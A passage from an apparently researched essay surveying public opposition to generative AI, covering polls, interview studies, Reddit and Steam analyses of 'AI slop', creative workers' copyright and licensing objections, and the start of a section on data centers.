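How often people mention a worry is also a poor guide to how much it affects their opinion. In Britain, creative work and ownership came up in only 10% of interviews, but the people who raised it were more negative and more engaged than those who raised any other theme. One man aged 55 or over said it was "enraging" to see AI companies take the work of writers and artists who were "barely scraping by". Among Claude users, unreliability was the most common worry, at 27%, but many people who complained about it apparently still liked the chatbot.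 The best predictor of a negative view of AI overall was worry about jobs and the economy.

The interview studies are a poor guide to the views of committed opponents. YouGov's participants had all volunteered to talk to an AI interviewer, while Anthropic's already used Claude, and 67% of that group viewed AI positively. Someone who thinks machines should not hold conversations would probably have declined to take part in either, so these studies are especially likely to miss ontological objections. The AI researchers were even more favorable to AI, with 87% saying its benefits at least balance its risks.

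### Is the fear of decline a form of human exceptionalism?

Pew's researchers, not the respondents, chose the phrase "erosion of human abilities", which may suggest a belief that humans are special. The respondents they quote mostly write about bad habits. A woman in her thirties says that people tend to take the easiest path, and that overcoming obstacles "is essential to forming our character". Her complaint would apply equally to a child who grew up with servants. A schoolteacher in her forties wants children to develop curiosity and critical thinking "with our own human brains" instead of passing the difficulty to AI.

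Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, read out more answers in her interview with 80,000 Hours. One respondent said people were giving up creative freedom and mental challenge "for the sake of convenience". Another believed humans evolved to need deep relationships and a purpose, and that technology replaces these "all too easily but inadequately". This person also blamed social media, so the objection is not specific to AI.

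All four objections are about human decline. None of these people says that AI, by its nature, shouldn't write essays or solve problems. The teacher, for example, would lose her reason for objecting if children who used AI became more curious. However, Pew picked these quotations from more than a thousand answers, so they may not be typical.

These statements may still express human exceptionalism. The teacher describes curiosity and creativity as "human traits that I believe AI is slowly taking over from us", as if they belonged to us. Yam thinks she is hinting at "the essence of what makes us humans". If AI were always available and always wrote better than people do, losing the ability to write would do little practical harm, much as most of us get by without knowing how to make candles. Someone who still thought it a terrible loss would have to value human writing for its own sake. The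 woman who thinks that hardship forms character may well feel this way.

A British woman in another set of YouGov interviews comes closer to saying so. She objects to people who find a chatbot a better listener than a friend, and calls this "not natural / normal / a good thing at all". "Not natural" sounds like an objection to the machine's role, but she then tells people to stop being selfish and thinking only about what they get out of a conversation, which is again a worry about character.

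Most of the answers better support the case against this reading. People can value an ability in humans without believing that machines cannot or should not have it, just as a parent can make a child walk to school without objecting to cars. The fear that skills will decline is even hard to reconcile with the belief that machines can't really think or create, because people stop practicing a skill only when the machine's work is good enough to replace theirs.

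The worry also seems to reflect experience. Of the Claude users who feared weaker thinking, 46% said they had seen it firsthand. Anthropic found that 24% of teachers had noticed signs of it, compared with 4% of tradespeople. We would expect this gap if the worry came from watching students hand in work they hadn't done. These teachers had chosen to use Claude, so it seems less likely that they noticed more signs because they already disliked AI.

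Many of the worried users do not object to a machine doing the task. An Israeli lawyer who uses AI to review contracts fears losing the ability to read them alone. A South Korean who earned excellent grades with AI's answers feels guilty about not learning the material. In YouGov's British interviews, a Welsh woman who thinks AI makes people passive asks only that it not be the default, because "you should think first".

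Like human exceptionalists, most of these people value human effort, but they make no claim about what machines are. It might reassure them if schools made students write their own drafts, or if chatbots made users attempt a problem before helping.

In YouGov's American interviews, a woman aged 25 to 34 says that "humanity creates art for a purpose and reason" and that someone who types a prompt isn't creating anything. Her objection is clearly about what it means to create art, so a better image generator would not resolve it. She also objects on practical grounds, saying that AI art is poor in quality and all looks the same.

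### What a question about risk leaves out

Pew asked about the risks of AI for society, so people naturally replied with bad consequences. That wording discourages ontological and rights-based objections. Someone who believes that a poem has to come from a person would hardly call a machine-made poem a risk, and a novelist who wanted to be asked before a company used her books might not think of that as a risk to society. When Pew asked why the benefits were low, 9% expressed a general dislike of AI, compared with 1% for the question about risks, although different people answered that question.

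Other surveys show the same influence of wording. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that Americans who explained why they think AI is unsafe mainly mentioned inaccurate information, malicious use and too little control. These are all safety problems, as expected from a question about safety.

People may also hold views that they don't volunteer. When Pew asked directly, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, yet religion is not a category among the reasons people gave for rating AI's risks as high. Claude users raised 2.3 concerns on average in a full interview, so a person who typed one line for Pew probably had other concerns too.

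"AI" also covers much more than generative AI. Yam says a notable share of respondents brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films about machines that turn on people. Some of the 9% who fear AI "taking over" may have had such machines in mind, and may not object to a chatbot that writes emails.

Finally, some people can't or won't explain their views. In Pew's high-risk group, 16% gave no answer and another 4% gave one too unclear to code. Some were probably in a hurry, but a person with a strong, vague aversion to AI could easily have left the question blank too.

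## Online discussion and the complaint about low-quality content

People complain about AI on social media unprompted, so a questionnaire can't have suggested the complaint to them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, which are topic forums on Reddit. Of these forums, 21 exist to oppose, support or argue about AI. Excluding deleted and very short posts, their monthly volume grew from 124 posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026.

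The drawback is that nobody chose these writers at random. Most researchers who study them also count something other than their reasons.

### What researchers have counted

Zhang and colleagues measured hostility by having a language model label each post as toxic or not, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They compared the model's labels with human labels for 766 posts. In the forums devoted to the dispute, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in four general AI forums.

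In the general forums, about two-thirds of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. In the anti-AI forums, 46.5% attacked people who use or defend AI, and in the pro-AI forums, 67.2% attacked AI's critics. Neither the practical account nor human exceptionalism explains this well. Much of the anger seems to come from a feud between the two camps, which could continue even if the original grievances were resolved.

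On r/clankers, a forum named after a derogatory term for AI systems, Zhang and colleagues classified 84.1% of toxic posts as attacks on AI systems. This looks more like hostility to machines themselves, but the category also includes attacks on what the systems produce, such as a rude remark about an ugly picture.

Other large studies don't rank reasons either. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) measured trust and distrust in 230,576 Reddit posts. *Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Creative Industries* (2026) looked for common words, phrases and themes in 3,991 posts and comments.

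Two smaller counts do cover reasons for opposing AI, but both are weak evidence. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) sorted 93 posts about ethics from creative forums. Effects on jobs, creative work and education made up 38.7%, misuse and safety 18.3%, copyright 8.6%, and comparisons between AI and humans 8.6%. Because the first category combines jobs with creative work, it could include posts from both an illustrator who lost a commission and someone who thinks machines shouldn't make art.

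*Why do people hate AI*, an anonymous analysis of 19,933 YouTube comments, is the other count. General anxiety and moral concern accounted for 49.3% of the comments, and human meaning, authenticity and declining skills for 14.0%. Jobs accounted for 5.2%, scams and deepfakes for 4.8%, the environment for 2.7% and copyright for 2.4%. The author chose 20 popular videos, mostly skeptical of AI, and took up to 1,000 comments from each, so these are the views of people who watch such videos. The author put each comment in only one category and calls the categories approximate.

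The category behind the 49.3% figure seems to have collected comments that named no particular concern, such as "i hate how much ai has improved since this video was posted". A person who fears for their job could easily have written that, so the figure is not clear evidence of a deep objection to AI itself.

### Where the word "slop" came from

The complaint that AI is filling the internet with slop is much more prominent online than in the polls. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word to around 1400 and, before that, to Old English words for dung and slime. It later came to mean animal feed and refuse. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture that they found lazy and all alike. They began using it for AI images after programs such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared.

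In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a new definition of "slop" as very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Merriam-Webster then chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year.

The word "especially" in the dictionary definition means that human work can also count as slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) likewise observes that people sometimes see slop in human-written text and don't see it in plenty of AI text. People were already using the insult for bad human work, which slightly favors the practical account.

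### How much of it there is

Nobody has a good count of low-quality AI content. Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" tracks, which Li and Banks describe as AI-generated. The best record of AI use over time comes from Steam, the online game store, which has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, found disclosures on 5.6% of releases in 2024 and 10.3% in 2025. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) gives roughly 20% for 2025. These figures rely on developers' honesty, so the true share is probably higher. They also count AI use of any quality, so a good game with one AI-generated song would be included.

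How much AI content people see depends on what platforms recommend as well as on how much others upload. Li and Banks describe one AI video with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat.

Suspicion of AI content can also spread faster than the content does. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, found that AI images made up less than 0.2% of image posts in Reddit's art forums through 2023, yet users kept accusing one another of using AI. The researchers could count only images whose posters admitted using AI, and image generators have become far more common since. Still, some of the accusations were probably false, which harms the artists accused.

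### What platforms and moderators have done

Social media companies both fight slop and encourage it. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called managing AI slop a priority for 2026, but YouTube has also built Google's video generator into its short-video service. TikTok labels some AI content automatically, but its rewards program pays creators for videos that attract many views, regardless of how the videos were made. Pinterest has added tools for filtering out AI images. At Meta, by contrast, Facebook vice president Jagjit Chawla said that Facebook treats slop the same as human-made content and lets its recommendation algorithm respond to what users like.

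This leaves users to train the algorithm themselves, and many find they can't. Some people in Li and Banks' study had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, but slop kept appearing in their feeds.

Reddit's volunteer moderators have often banned AI content. In *AI Rules?* (2024), an analysis of community rules, 55% of the rules about AI were unqualified bans. Far fewer gave a reason, with 13% mentioning low quality, 11% low effort and 3% spam. A ban without a stated reason could reflect either practical grievances or human exceptionalism.

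Some moderators' explanations fit a practical grievance, and others fit human exceptionalism. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), one moderator objects to the workload created when AI floods moderators with questionable posts. Another wrote, "Reddit is my pure and unpolluted land and AI is contaminating it." The word "contaminating" suggests that even a few good AI posts would be unwelcome.

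### What people object to in slop

Li and Banks read 516 posts and comments that contained the phrase "AI slop", written in six subreddits between January 2023 and October 2025. They developed their categories as they read, and one post could count toward several. These were the most common:

| Complaint or reaction | Posts and comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible defects, such as merged bodies and misspelled signs | 108 | 21% |
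| Cruel, violent or bigoted content | 92 | 18% |
| Enjoyment | 68 | 13% |
| Stories that make no sense | 63 | 12% |
| Blame for creators, advertisers and technology leaders | 60 | 12% |
| Repetitive content filling feeds | 43 | 8% |
| Platforms getting worse | 41 | 8% |
| Falsehoods, scams and fake history | 39 | 8% |
| No human author or original idea | 35 | 7% |
| Loss of control over what one sees | 30 | 6% |
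| Harm to jobs, creators, children or the environment | 25 | 5% |

Most of these complaints are practical. Many have little to do with AI itself, since people would also object to a human animator who drew kittens in a blender. The share of complaints about visible defects is probably higher here than it would be elsewhere, because one of the forums, r/aifails, collects AI's mistakes and four others are about video and image sites.

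Slop wastes people's time and makes human work harder to find. One person said AI had made it "basically impossible to find decent content with ACTUAL history". Slop can also deceive people. Another person's parents had given up prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated advertisements.

Even people who enjoy AI videos dislike being fooled by them. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who chose to use an AI video service but still ask why videos carry no label and wonder whether the other commenters are real.

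Only 7% of the posts rejected content because a machine had made it. Some people cared more about having a human author than about quality. In one discussion, people liked the message of an AI image about accepting transgender children, but someone wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another person reluctantly agreed that even "Elsagate", a wave of disturbing children's videos on YouTube, had "artistry and effort" compared with AI slop.

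### The claim that no one meant it

Some critics think a machine-made picture or poem is worthless because nobody was trying to say anything with it. This objection is ontological, so filters, better models and honest labels would not answer it, though they would address complaints that AI content is too abundant, poor or unlabelled.

In practice it is hard to tell which objection a person has in mind. Bazzaz and Cooper collected 166,745 English-language reviews of Steam games that disclosed AI use and sampled 600 that mentioned AI. Three coders sorted the complaints, separating those about quality from rejections of AI on principle. They found this distinction the hardest to draw, and disagreed about which kind of complaint a reviewer was making when the review said only "AI slop".

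Reviewers often complain that no one cared about the work, and they usually mean the developer. They call AI content "lazy" and "soulless" because nobody seems to have checked it. One reviewer, annoyed by extra fingers and by tattoos that changed from panel to panel, was "not necessarily against using AI" as long as someone checked the results. Another praised a developer for using AI to sharpen the game's original artwork.

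Rejecting AI on principle isn't necessarily human exceptionalism either. One reviewer called a game close to a "perfect 100/100" but could not morally recommend it because its AI artwork set a bad precedent. Another gave a thumbs-down to a fun, free game, arguing that if nobody fights back, big publishers will feel free to "screw artists over". Both would object however good the art was, but the second reviewer's objection is practical because it concerns what will happen to artists. Other reviewers in the same category objected to stolen training data, which is a matter of rights.

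Bazzaz and Cooper's reviewers come closest to human exceptionalism when they say they would prefer worse art by a human to polished art by AI. But someone who only wanted artists to have work would say the same.

A single post can contain several of these objections. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces angry replies on Twitter to a man who had made a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools. One critic wrote that children deserve better than "badly cobbled together STOLEN art and words" and called the book a "soulless cash grab". Better pictures would answer the complaint about quality, licensed training data would answer the one about theft, and giving the book away would answer the one about a cash grab. The post doesn't show whether the critic would then stop calling the book soulless or would still call it that because no one really wrote it.

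Another reply calls it "incredibly dystopian" to teach children morality through an automatically generated book. This objection is closer to the pope's objection to machine-made homilies than to a complaint about low quality, because better writing would not resolve it.

The absence of a person is also a practical problem on social networks. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, two alternatives to Twitter that give users more control. One said that "the point is people talking to each other", and another imagined a future of "LLMs [large language models] talking to each other". Someone who joins a network to meet people can't do that if the replies come from machines, however well written they are. Some who valued human conversation still welcomed AI for translating posts or describing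 images, which helps more people take part.

### Why online complaints differ from national surveys

Complaints about slop and stolen art are very common in online arguments about AI, but Americans rarely mentioned art when Pew asked them to explain AI's risks, and Pew had no category for low-quality content. Pew's wording explains some of this difference, since few people would call a tedious video a risk to society. But online discussion would differ from a national survey even if everyone were answering the same question.

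Most people who encounter AI content never write about it. Only 4.7% of the reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper collected for AI-disclosing games mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those recommended the game, compared with 68.4% of all reviews of these games. Reading only the reviews that mention AI would therefore make players seem much unhappier than they are. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, also found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclose it.

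Even 68.4% is well below the 86.3% for games that use procedural generation, an older technique that builds levels or worlds from rules. Popular games count for more in these totals because they have more reviews. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, which counts each game once, the typical AI-disclosing game had 85.9% positive reviews. But when Bazzaz and Cooper gave each game equal weight, they still found that reviews of AI games were more negative in tone.

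The attitudes researchers find also depend on which website they study. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* found modestly more trust than distrust in AI, but many of the 39 subreddits it covered were for enthusiasts, such as r/PromptEngineering. Bluesky leans towards distrust. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, used lists of recommended accounts to find communities there, and identified 2,398 accounts in creative communities that reject AI but only 277 in those that use it. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) notes that Bluesky's users are also more left-wing than the US as a whole. After Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, in early 2026, it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. This probably reflects the views of Bluesky's users more than those of Americans in general.

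Reddit and Steam let users vote on what others write, and popular posts are easier to find. In an anti-AI forum, an angry comment about slop is likely to get more upvotes than a careful post about when AI is acceptable. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) argues that ranking posts by engagement and framing the issue as a choice between two sides narrow the debate about AI art.

How researchers choose their samples can add to this effect. Bazzaz and Cooper took the most upvoted eligible review for each game and made 70% of their sample negative, because negative reviews tend to give more detail. Their sample is useful for identifying kinds of objections, but it can't show how common each one is.

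People also learn from each other what to complain about. Banks and Li (2025), in *Wherefore Art Thou*, found ten themes in online debates about AI art, most of which stayed fairly stable over time. Debates about fair use, the copyright rule that permits some unlicensed copying, changed in response to legal events, while those comparing human and machine learning changed in response to new technology. The themes may have been stable because people were repeating stock arguments, as Kumar and colleagues believe, or because their grievances hadn't changed.

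Huynh and colleagues adapted a model of how diseases spread to distinguish people who react to news directly from people who start posting because accounts they follow have done so. When they applied it to discussion of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1, the groups that reacted most strongly to the news were not always those in which the topic spread best from person to person. They tracked keywords, not arguments, but researchers could use a similar method to study how complaints about water use or stolen art spread.

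People may sincerely believe an argument they picked up from others, though it may matter less to them than their posts suggest. When Mahinpei and colleagues asked participants to think aloud about seven specific uses of AI, few were simply for or against AI. One participant called AI's social harms "pretty indisputable", but said lower energy use, or consent and payment for training data, could change some of their opinions. Another was "not immune to the environmental concerns" but cared more about whether they could trust large corporations with their information.

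## Creative workers, copyright and consent

The complaint that generative AI runs on stolen work is about how companies train it. A developer collects billions of texts, pictures or songs, often from the internet, and trains a model on them. A language model learns to predict missing words, and an image model learns to remove visual noise from pictures. After each attempt, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Many of the collected works are under copyright, as the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and developers have often used them without asking, paying or crediting their creators. Ellie Peers of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain calls this "industrial-scale theft" in IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025).

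AI companies reply that their models learn from these works without keeping copies. Google told the British government that its models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. But models sometimes memorize their training data. The Publishers Association, a British trade body, pointed to one that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel verbatim. Creators also object when nothing of theirs appears in the output, because they never agreed to the training. Many can't find out whether a company used their work. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024) surveyed 459 artists, and over 80% thought developers should have to disclose the artworks they train on, according to AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025).

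Courts have not settled whether such training is legal. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, and creators and companies had reportedly filed more than 70 copyright cases by March 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, but only for pirating their books. Plagiarism Today's *Something That Gives Me Hope with AI* points out that the court in that case held that the training itself was fair use. Other courts may disagree. In Germany, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its model had memorized song lyrics. An English court largely rejected a similar claim against the image generator Stable Diffusion because it saw no evidence that the model contained copies of the pictures at issue, but that judgment was under appeal in March 2026.

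### What creative workers object to

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 illustrators, designers and other visual artists, and found that 99% disliked generative AI and 92% strongly disliked it. They recruited 35 respondents through a convention and trusted contacts, and the rest on social media, asking the latter for a portfolio or other proof of their profession. Artists in general are probably less hostile, because recruitment began with the first author's own network and the invitation described a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which the researchers admit may have attracted people with strong negative views.

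Two surveys of writers included more questions about copyright. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, who volunteered in late 2024 for a chance to win one of three $200 prizes. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing staff in early 2025.

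| | Visual artists (Jiang and colleagues) | Australian authors (Liang and colleagues) | UK novelists (University of Cambridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid training is unfair | – | 91% | – |
| Would keep their work out of training | – | 79%, even if paid | 93%, if they had to opt out |
| AI has already cut their income or cost them work | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| AI competes with them or could replace their work | 80% | 70% | 51% |
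| Do not use generative AI in their work | 85% | 82% | 67% |

The rows come from differently worded questions. The Australian 7%, for example, covers only people who were certain they had lost job opportunities to AI, while the British 51% covers people who thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. None of the three surveys asked people for their main objection, so we can't use them to rank the objections. But far more Australian authors call unpaid training unfair than are sure they have lost work, so most of them can't be objecting because of work they know they have lost, though they may be objecting because they fear losing it in the future.

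Photographers report larger losses. In a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58% said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). The average loss was around £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier. They also showed fewer pictures on their websites, an average of 9,000 each, down from 14,000. The association thinks they fear that AI companies will copy the pictures. If so, they are worried enough to hide work from potential clients. But the number of commissioned images they licensed fell by more than half over the same period, so they may have had less work to show.

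People who make video games seem to have quickly become more negative about generative AI. The Game Developers Conference (GDC) annual survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), covers more than 2,300 people, just over half of them in the United States. It found that 52% thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Part of the rise may come from changes to the survey, which GDC says make comparisons between years difficult. Artists were the most negative, at 64%, while executives were among the most likely to see a positive effect.

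GDC also asked what considerations or values guide people's decisions about using AI, and received over 1,600 written answers. About 30% opposed using it for anything. Their biggest concerns were the source of the training data, energy use and jobs. However, GDC sorted the answers with an AI tool and didn't publish a figure for each concern. Answers often combined several of these concerns. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

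Other surveys found creative workers who like AI but object to unlicensed training. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) puts 41% of creative professionals in a "Pragmatic Middle". Of this group, 92% say companies shouldn't train AI on artists' work without consent, and 86% say AI has been positive for their own work. Adobe sells design software and AI tools, so it has an obvious interest in finding satisfied users. Still, people who say AI has been good for their work are unlikely to be using consent as a cover for a general dislike of AI.

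Many creative workers distinguish between AI that helps them and AI that does the whole job. Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* describes a company survey of 1,792 musicians, YouTubers and other creators in early 2026. Almost 60% were happy to use AI assistance, but only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable. Among the British novelists, 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels and 87% about it writing even short sections, compared with 43% for editing and 30% for looking up facts.

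An objection to unlicensed training can't explain that pattern by itself. A chatbot that looks up the date of a battle may have learned from the same pirated novels as one that drafts a chapter, so the objection applies equally to both. Novelists must have another objection to AI writing fiction. It could be competition, because a research assistant doesn't take a novelist's readers, or a belief about what a novel is. Clementine Collett, who ran the study, says many of the people she spoke to thought that novels exist to convey human complexity and that AI "cannot understand what it means to be human".

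The novelist Tracy Chevalier objects to generative AI on both practical and human-exceptionalist grounds. She worries that publishers will choose AI novels because they are cheaper to produce, and that readers will buy them as they buy machine-made sweaters instead of hand-knitted ones. She also asks people to cherish "the intrinsic value of work that is human made". Paying her for the use of her books would not address either concern.

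### The British government's consultation

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the British government asked the public how copyright law should treat AI training. The government preferred a plan that would let companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out. Of the 11,520 responses, 3% supported this plan, 81% supported requiring a license in every case, 10% supported leaving the law unchanged, and very few supported letting companies train on everything with no opt-out. News stories often put support for the licensing option at 88%, a figure from the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), which counted only the responses sent through the online survey.

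The consultation was open to anyone, and most responses reflected the views of creators and the companies that own their work. Over 3,000 used campaigners' template text. Most respondents from the technology sector favored one of the two plans that would have allowed training without a license. The 81% is therefore poor evidence of what the British public thinks, though it is good evidence that the creative industries are united and well organized.

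Many creators complained that AI would learn from their work without payment and then compete with them. One template letter said that small creators would be the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to competition from models trained on their work. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected to the principle of an opt-out, saying that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Officials also noticed that many respondents were strongly negative about AI in general, while others supported AI and criticized only the way companies had developed it. They didn't publish how many held each view, which would have helped in choosing between the two accounts. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan and said it needed more evidence before changing the law.

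### What the public thinks about consent and payment

Pollsters have asked the general public much less about this. In an April 2023 survey of US adults, 70% said artists should be compensated when someone uses generative AI to copy their work or style, according to Statista's *Attitudes towards the usage of generative AI for copying artists' work*. Yet 44% said they had used AI to copy someone's artwork. Many people evidently support paying artists but don't feel strongly enough about it to stop copying their work.

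More recent surveys measure comfort instead. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) reports surveys of American music listeners by the entertainment data company Luminate. The latest covered 1,420 people aged 13 and over in November and December 2025. The net figures below are the share who were comfortable minus the share who were uncomfortable.

| AI used for | Comfortable | Indifferent | Uncomfortable | Net, late 2025 | Net, May 2025 |
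|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentals | 29% | 30% | 42% | −13 | −4 |
| Lyrics | 26% | 29% | 45% | −19 | −11 |
| A new song composed by AI | 24% | 30% | 46% | −22 | −13 |
| A new song performed by an AI voice | 24% | 27% | 49% | −25 | −17 |
| A new song in the style or sound of a human artist | 23% | 27% | 50% | −27 | −16 |

Listeners disliked imitation of a human artist most, as we would expect if they cared about artists' rights. But they disliked it only slightly more than a song performed by an AI voice that imitates nobody, and in May they had disliked it slightly less than that song. Copying a particular artist therefore seems to explain little of their discomfort. Luminate's later *AI & Media* (2026) found that audiences were most uncomfortable when AI generates everything or replaces a human performance, which either practical grievances or human exceptionalism could explain.

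Opinion fell fastest among listeners in Gen Z and the generation after it, whose net comfort with imitation of human artists dropped from −6 to −27 in about six months. Luminate didn't ask why, but Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* quotes Schomer's guesses, which include musicians' campaigns against AI, fatigue with AI in everyday life, and young people's worries about finding work. Luminate also didn't ask whether people would feel better about a song if the artist had agreed to the imitation and been paid for it.

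### Would licensed training data satisfy the critics?

In a post about what people mean by "I hate AI", the blogger derenrich doubts that copying without permission is the real grievance. He points out that companies trained translation software on unlicensed text for years without provoking comparable anger.

One reply is that competing with the people you copied from is part of the wrong. A baker may not mind much if a historian photographs her private recipes to study them. If a rival photographs them and opens a shop next door, she will be furious, and her anger will have nothing to do with who or what is allowed to bake. American courts make a similar distinction when they decide whether a use is fair, because they consider whether it would substitute for the original or damage its market. This test is older than generative AI, so critics didn't invent it to justify their dislike.

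Translation is an awkward case for this reply, though, because translation programs learned partly from human translators' work and now compete with them. People may have complained less because early programs were too poor to replace a good translator, or because few readers could name a translator whose work a company might have taken. They may also regard translation as less personal than painting, which would support the human exceptionalism explanation. The comparison can't show which of these reasons mattered.

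Licensing also wouldn't end competition from AI, because artists who refuse to license their pictures can still lose commissions to a model trained on the work of those who agreed.

**What authors say about licensing.** Authors' answers vary widely between surveys. In Australia, 79% would refuse to let a company train on their existing books even for payment, and 77% said the same of future books. Liang and colleagues argue that if authors cared only about money, they should have been more willing to license older works. This argument is weak, because a model trained on an author's old novels can compete with her next one. When an Australian publisher asked its authors to agree to AI licensing, the novelist Laura Jean McKay compared it to "being asked to sign our own death warrant". She objected to the licensing itself, even though the publisher had asked for her consent. Authors may also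 refuse simply because they have the right to withhold their work.

British authors seem more open to a deal. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81% of respondents to a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers, would welcome a collective license for AI training. In the Cambridge study, 86% of respondents preferred a system in which companies ask first and pay. The wording may explain much of the difference. The Australian survey asked authors what they would do with their own books, while these two asked what kind of system they would like, and an author who wants companies to ask permission may still plan to refuse it.

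Consent matters to some artists. One illustrator whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed had tried the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney, but stopped after learning that they used artists' work without permission. Since the illustrator had been willing to use them, the objection can't have been that machines should never make pictures. Other artists would want more than consent. The owner of a Norwegian game studio told GDC that the studio might consider AI if it were "ethically sourced" and practical, but had no use for tools that create artwork, "because creating the game is what gives us joy".

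Adobe's image generator, Firefly, offers a partial test because Adobe markets it as trained on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. It powers some of the AI features in Photoshop, which many artists already use. Yet 88% of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed never use AI to make images in their work, and only a handful chose to use tools such as Firefly. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's software for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work.

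Adobe's promise of licensed data did not persuade these artists, but some may not have believed it, and others had professional reasons to avoid AI of any kind. One said that art directors "will blacklist immediately" any illustrator caught using it, and another said that most conventions ban AI art from the areas where artists sell their work. Someone who would happily use Firefly in private might therefore avoid it at work.

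People who already use AI don't seem to insist on licensed data. Among game workers who use generative AI at work, 17% use Midjourney and 13% use Adobe's Generative Fill, which runs on Firefly. These workers may choose a tool for its quality or price, and they are not the people most likely to object, so their choices are weak evidence of what would satisfy critics.

**Licensed music services.** Music may eventually provide a better test. Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group sued the song generator Udio, then settled in late 2025. Warner also settled with Suno, the largest song generator. Both services must retrain their models entirely on licensed music, and they plan to let users make songs with the voices or styles of artists who opt in and are paid. These changes remove much of the original complaint, but they also introduce the kind of AI music that made listeners most uncomfortable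 in Luminate's survey.

Critics kept objecting after the settlements. In February 2026, artists' rights groups complained in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI songs dilute "the royalty pools of legitimate artists from whose music this slop is derived". Many streaming services divide royalties by each artist's share of all streams, so every genuine play of an AI song leaves slightly less for everyone else, even if the AI was trained on licensed music. So far the loss seems small, at least on Deezer, where AI songs make up about 44% of new uploads but less than 3% of streams, and Deezer doesn't pay for most of those streams because they come from bots.

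However, the letter is not a fair test of licensing. Suno had not yet replaced its old models when the groups wrote it, and Universal and Sony were still suing the company in March 2026. The letter also combines complaints about copying and competition, so it is unclear whether either would have been enough by itself.

Even when the licensed services are running, the people who complained may not get paid. The settlements are with record companies, and it is not yet clear how much money will reach musicians or how many of them will opt in. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and other creators, told the British government that few AI licensing deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small. A songwriter whose publisher licensed her catalog without asking her could still say that a company had trained on her work without her consent.

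## Data centers, energy and prices

Generative AI runs in data centers, and many Americans now oppose having one built near them. Their complaints about water, noise and power prices are among the most practical objections to AI, and paying artists for training data would not address them. If even these complaints turned out to mask a deeper objection, that would seriously weaken the view that people oppose AI because of practical grievances.

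### What a data center uses

A large AI data center holds thousands of chips that run day and night. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which operators have to remove before it damages the equipment. One common method is to let water evaporate, which uses the water up. Other centers pump the same water around a sealed loop and cool it with fans or refrigeration, which saves water but usually takes more electricity.

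In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) compare the electricity use of a 100-megawatt data center, which is modest for AI, to that of 90,000 homes. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, still under construction when they wrote, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. By the same comparison, it would use as much electricity as about a million homes.

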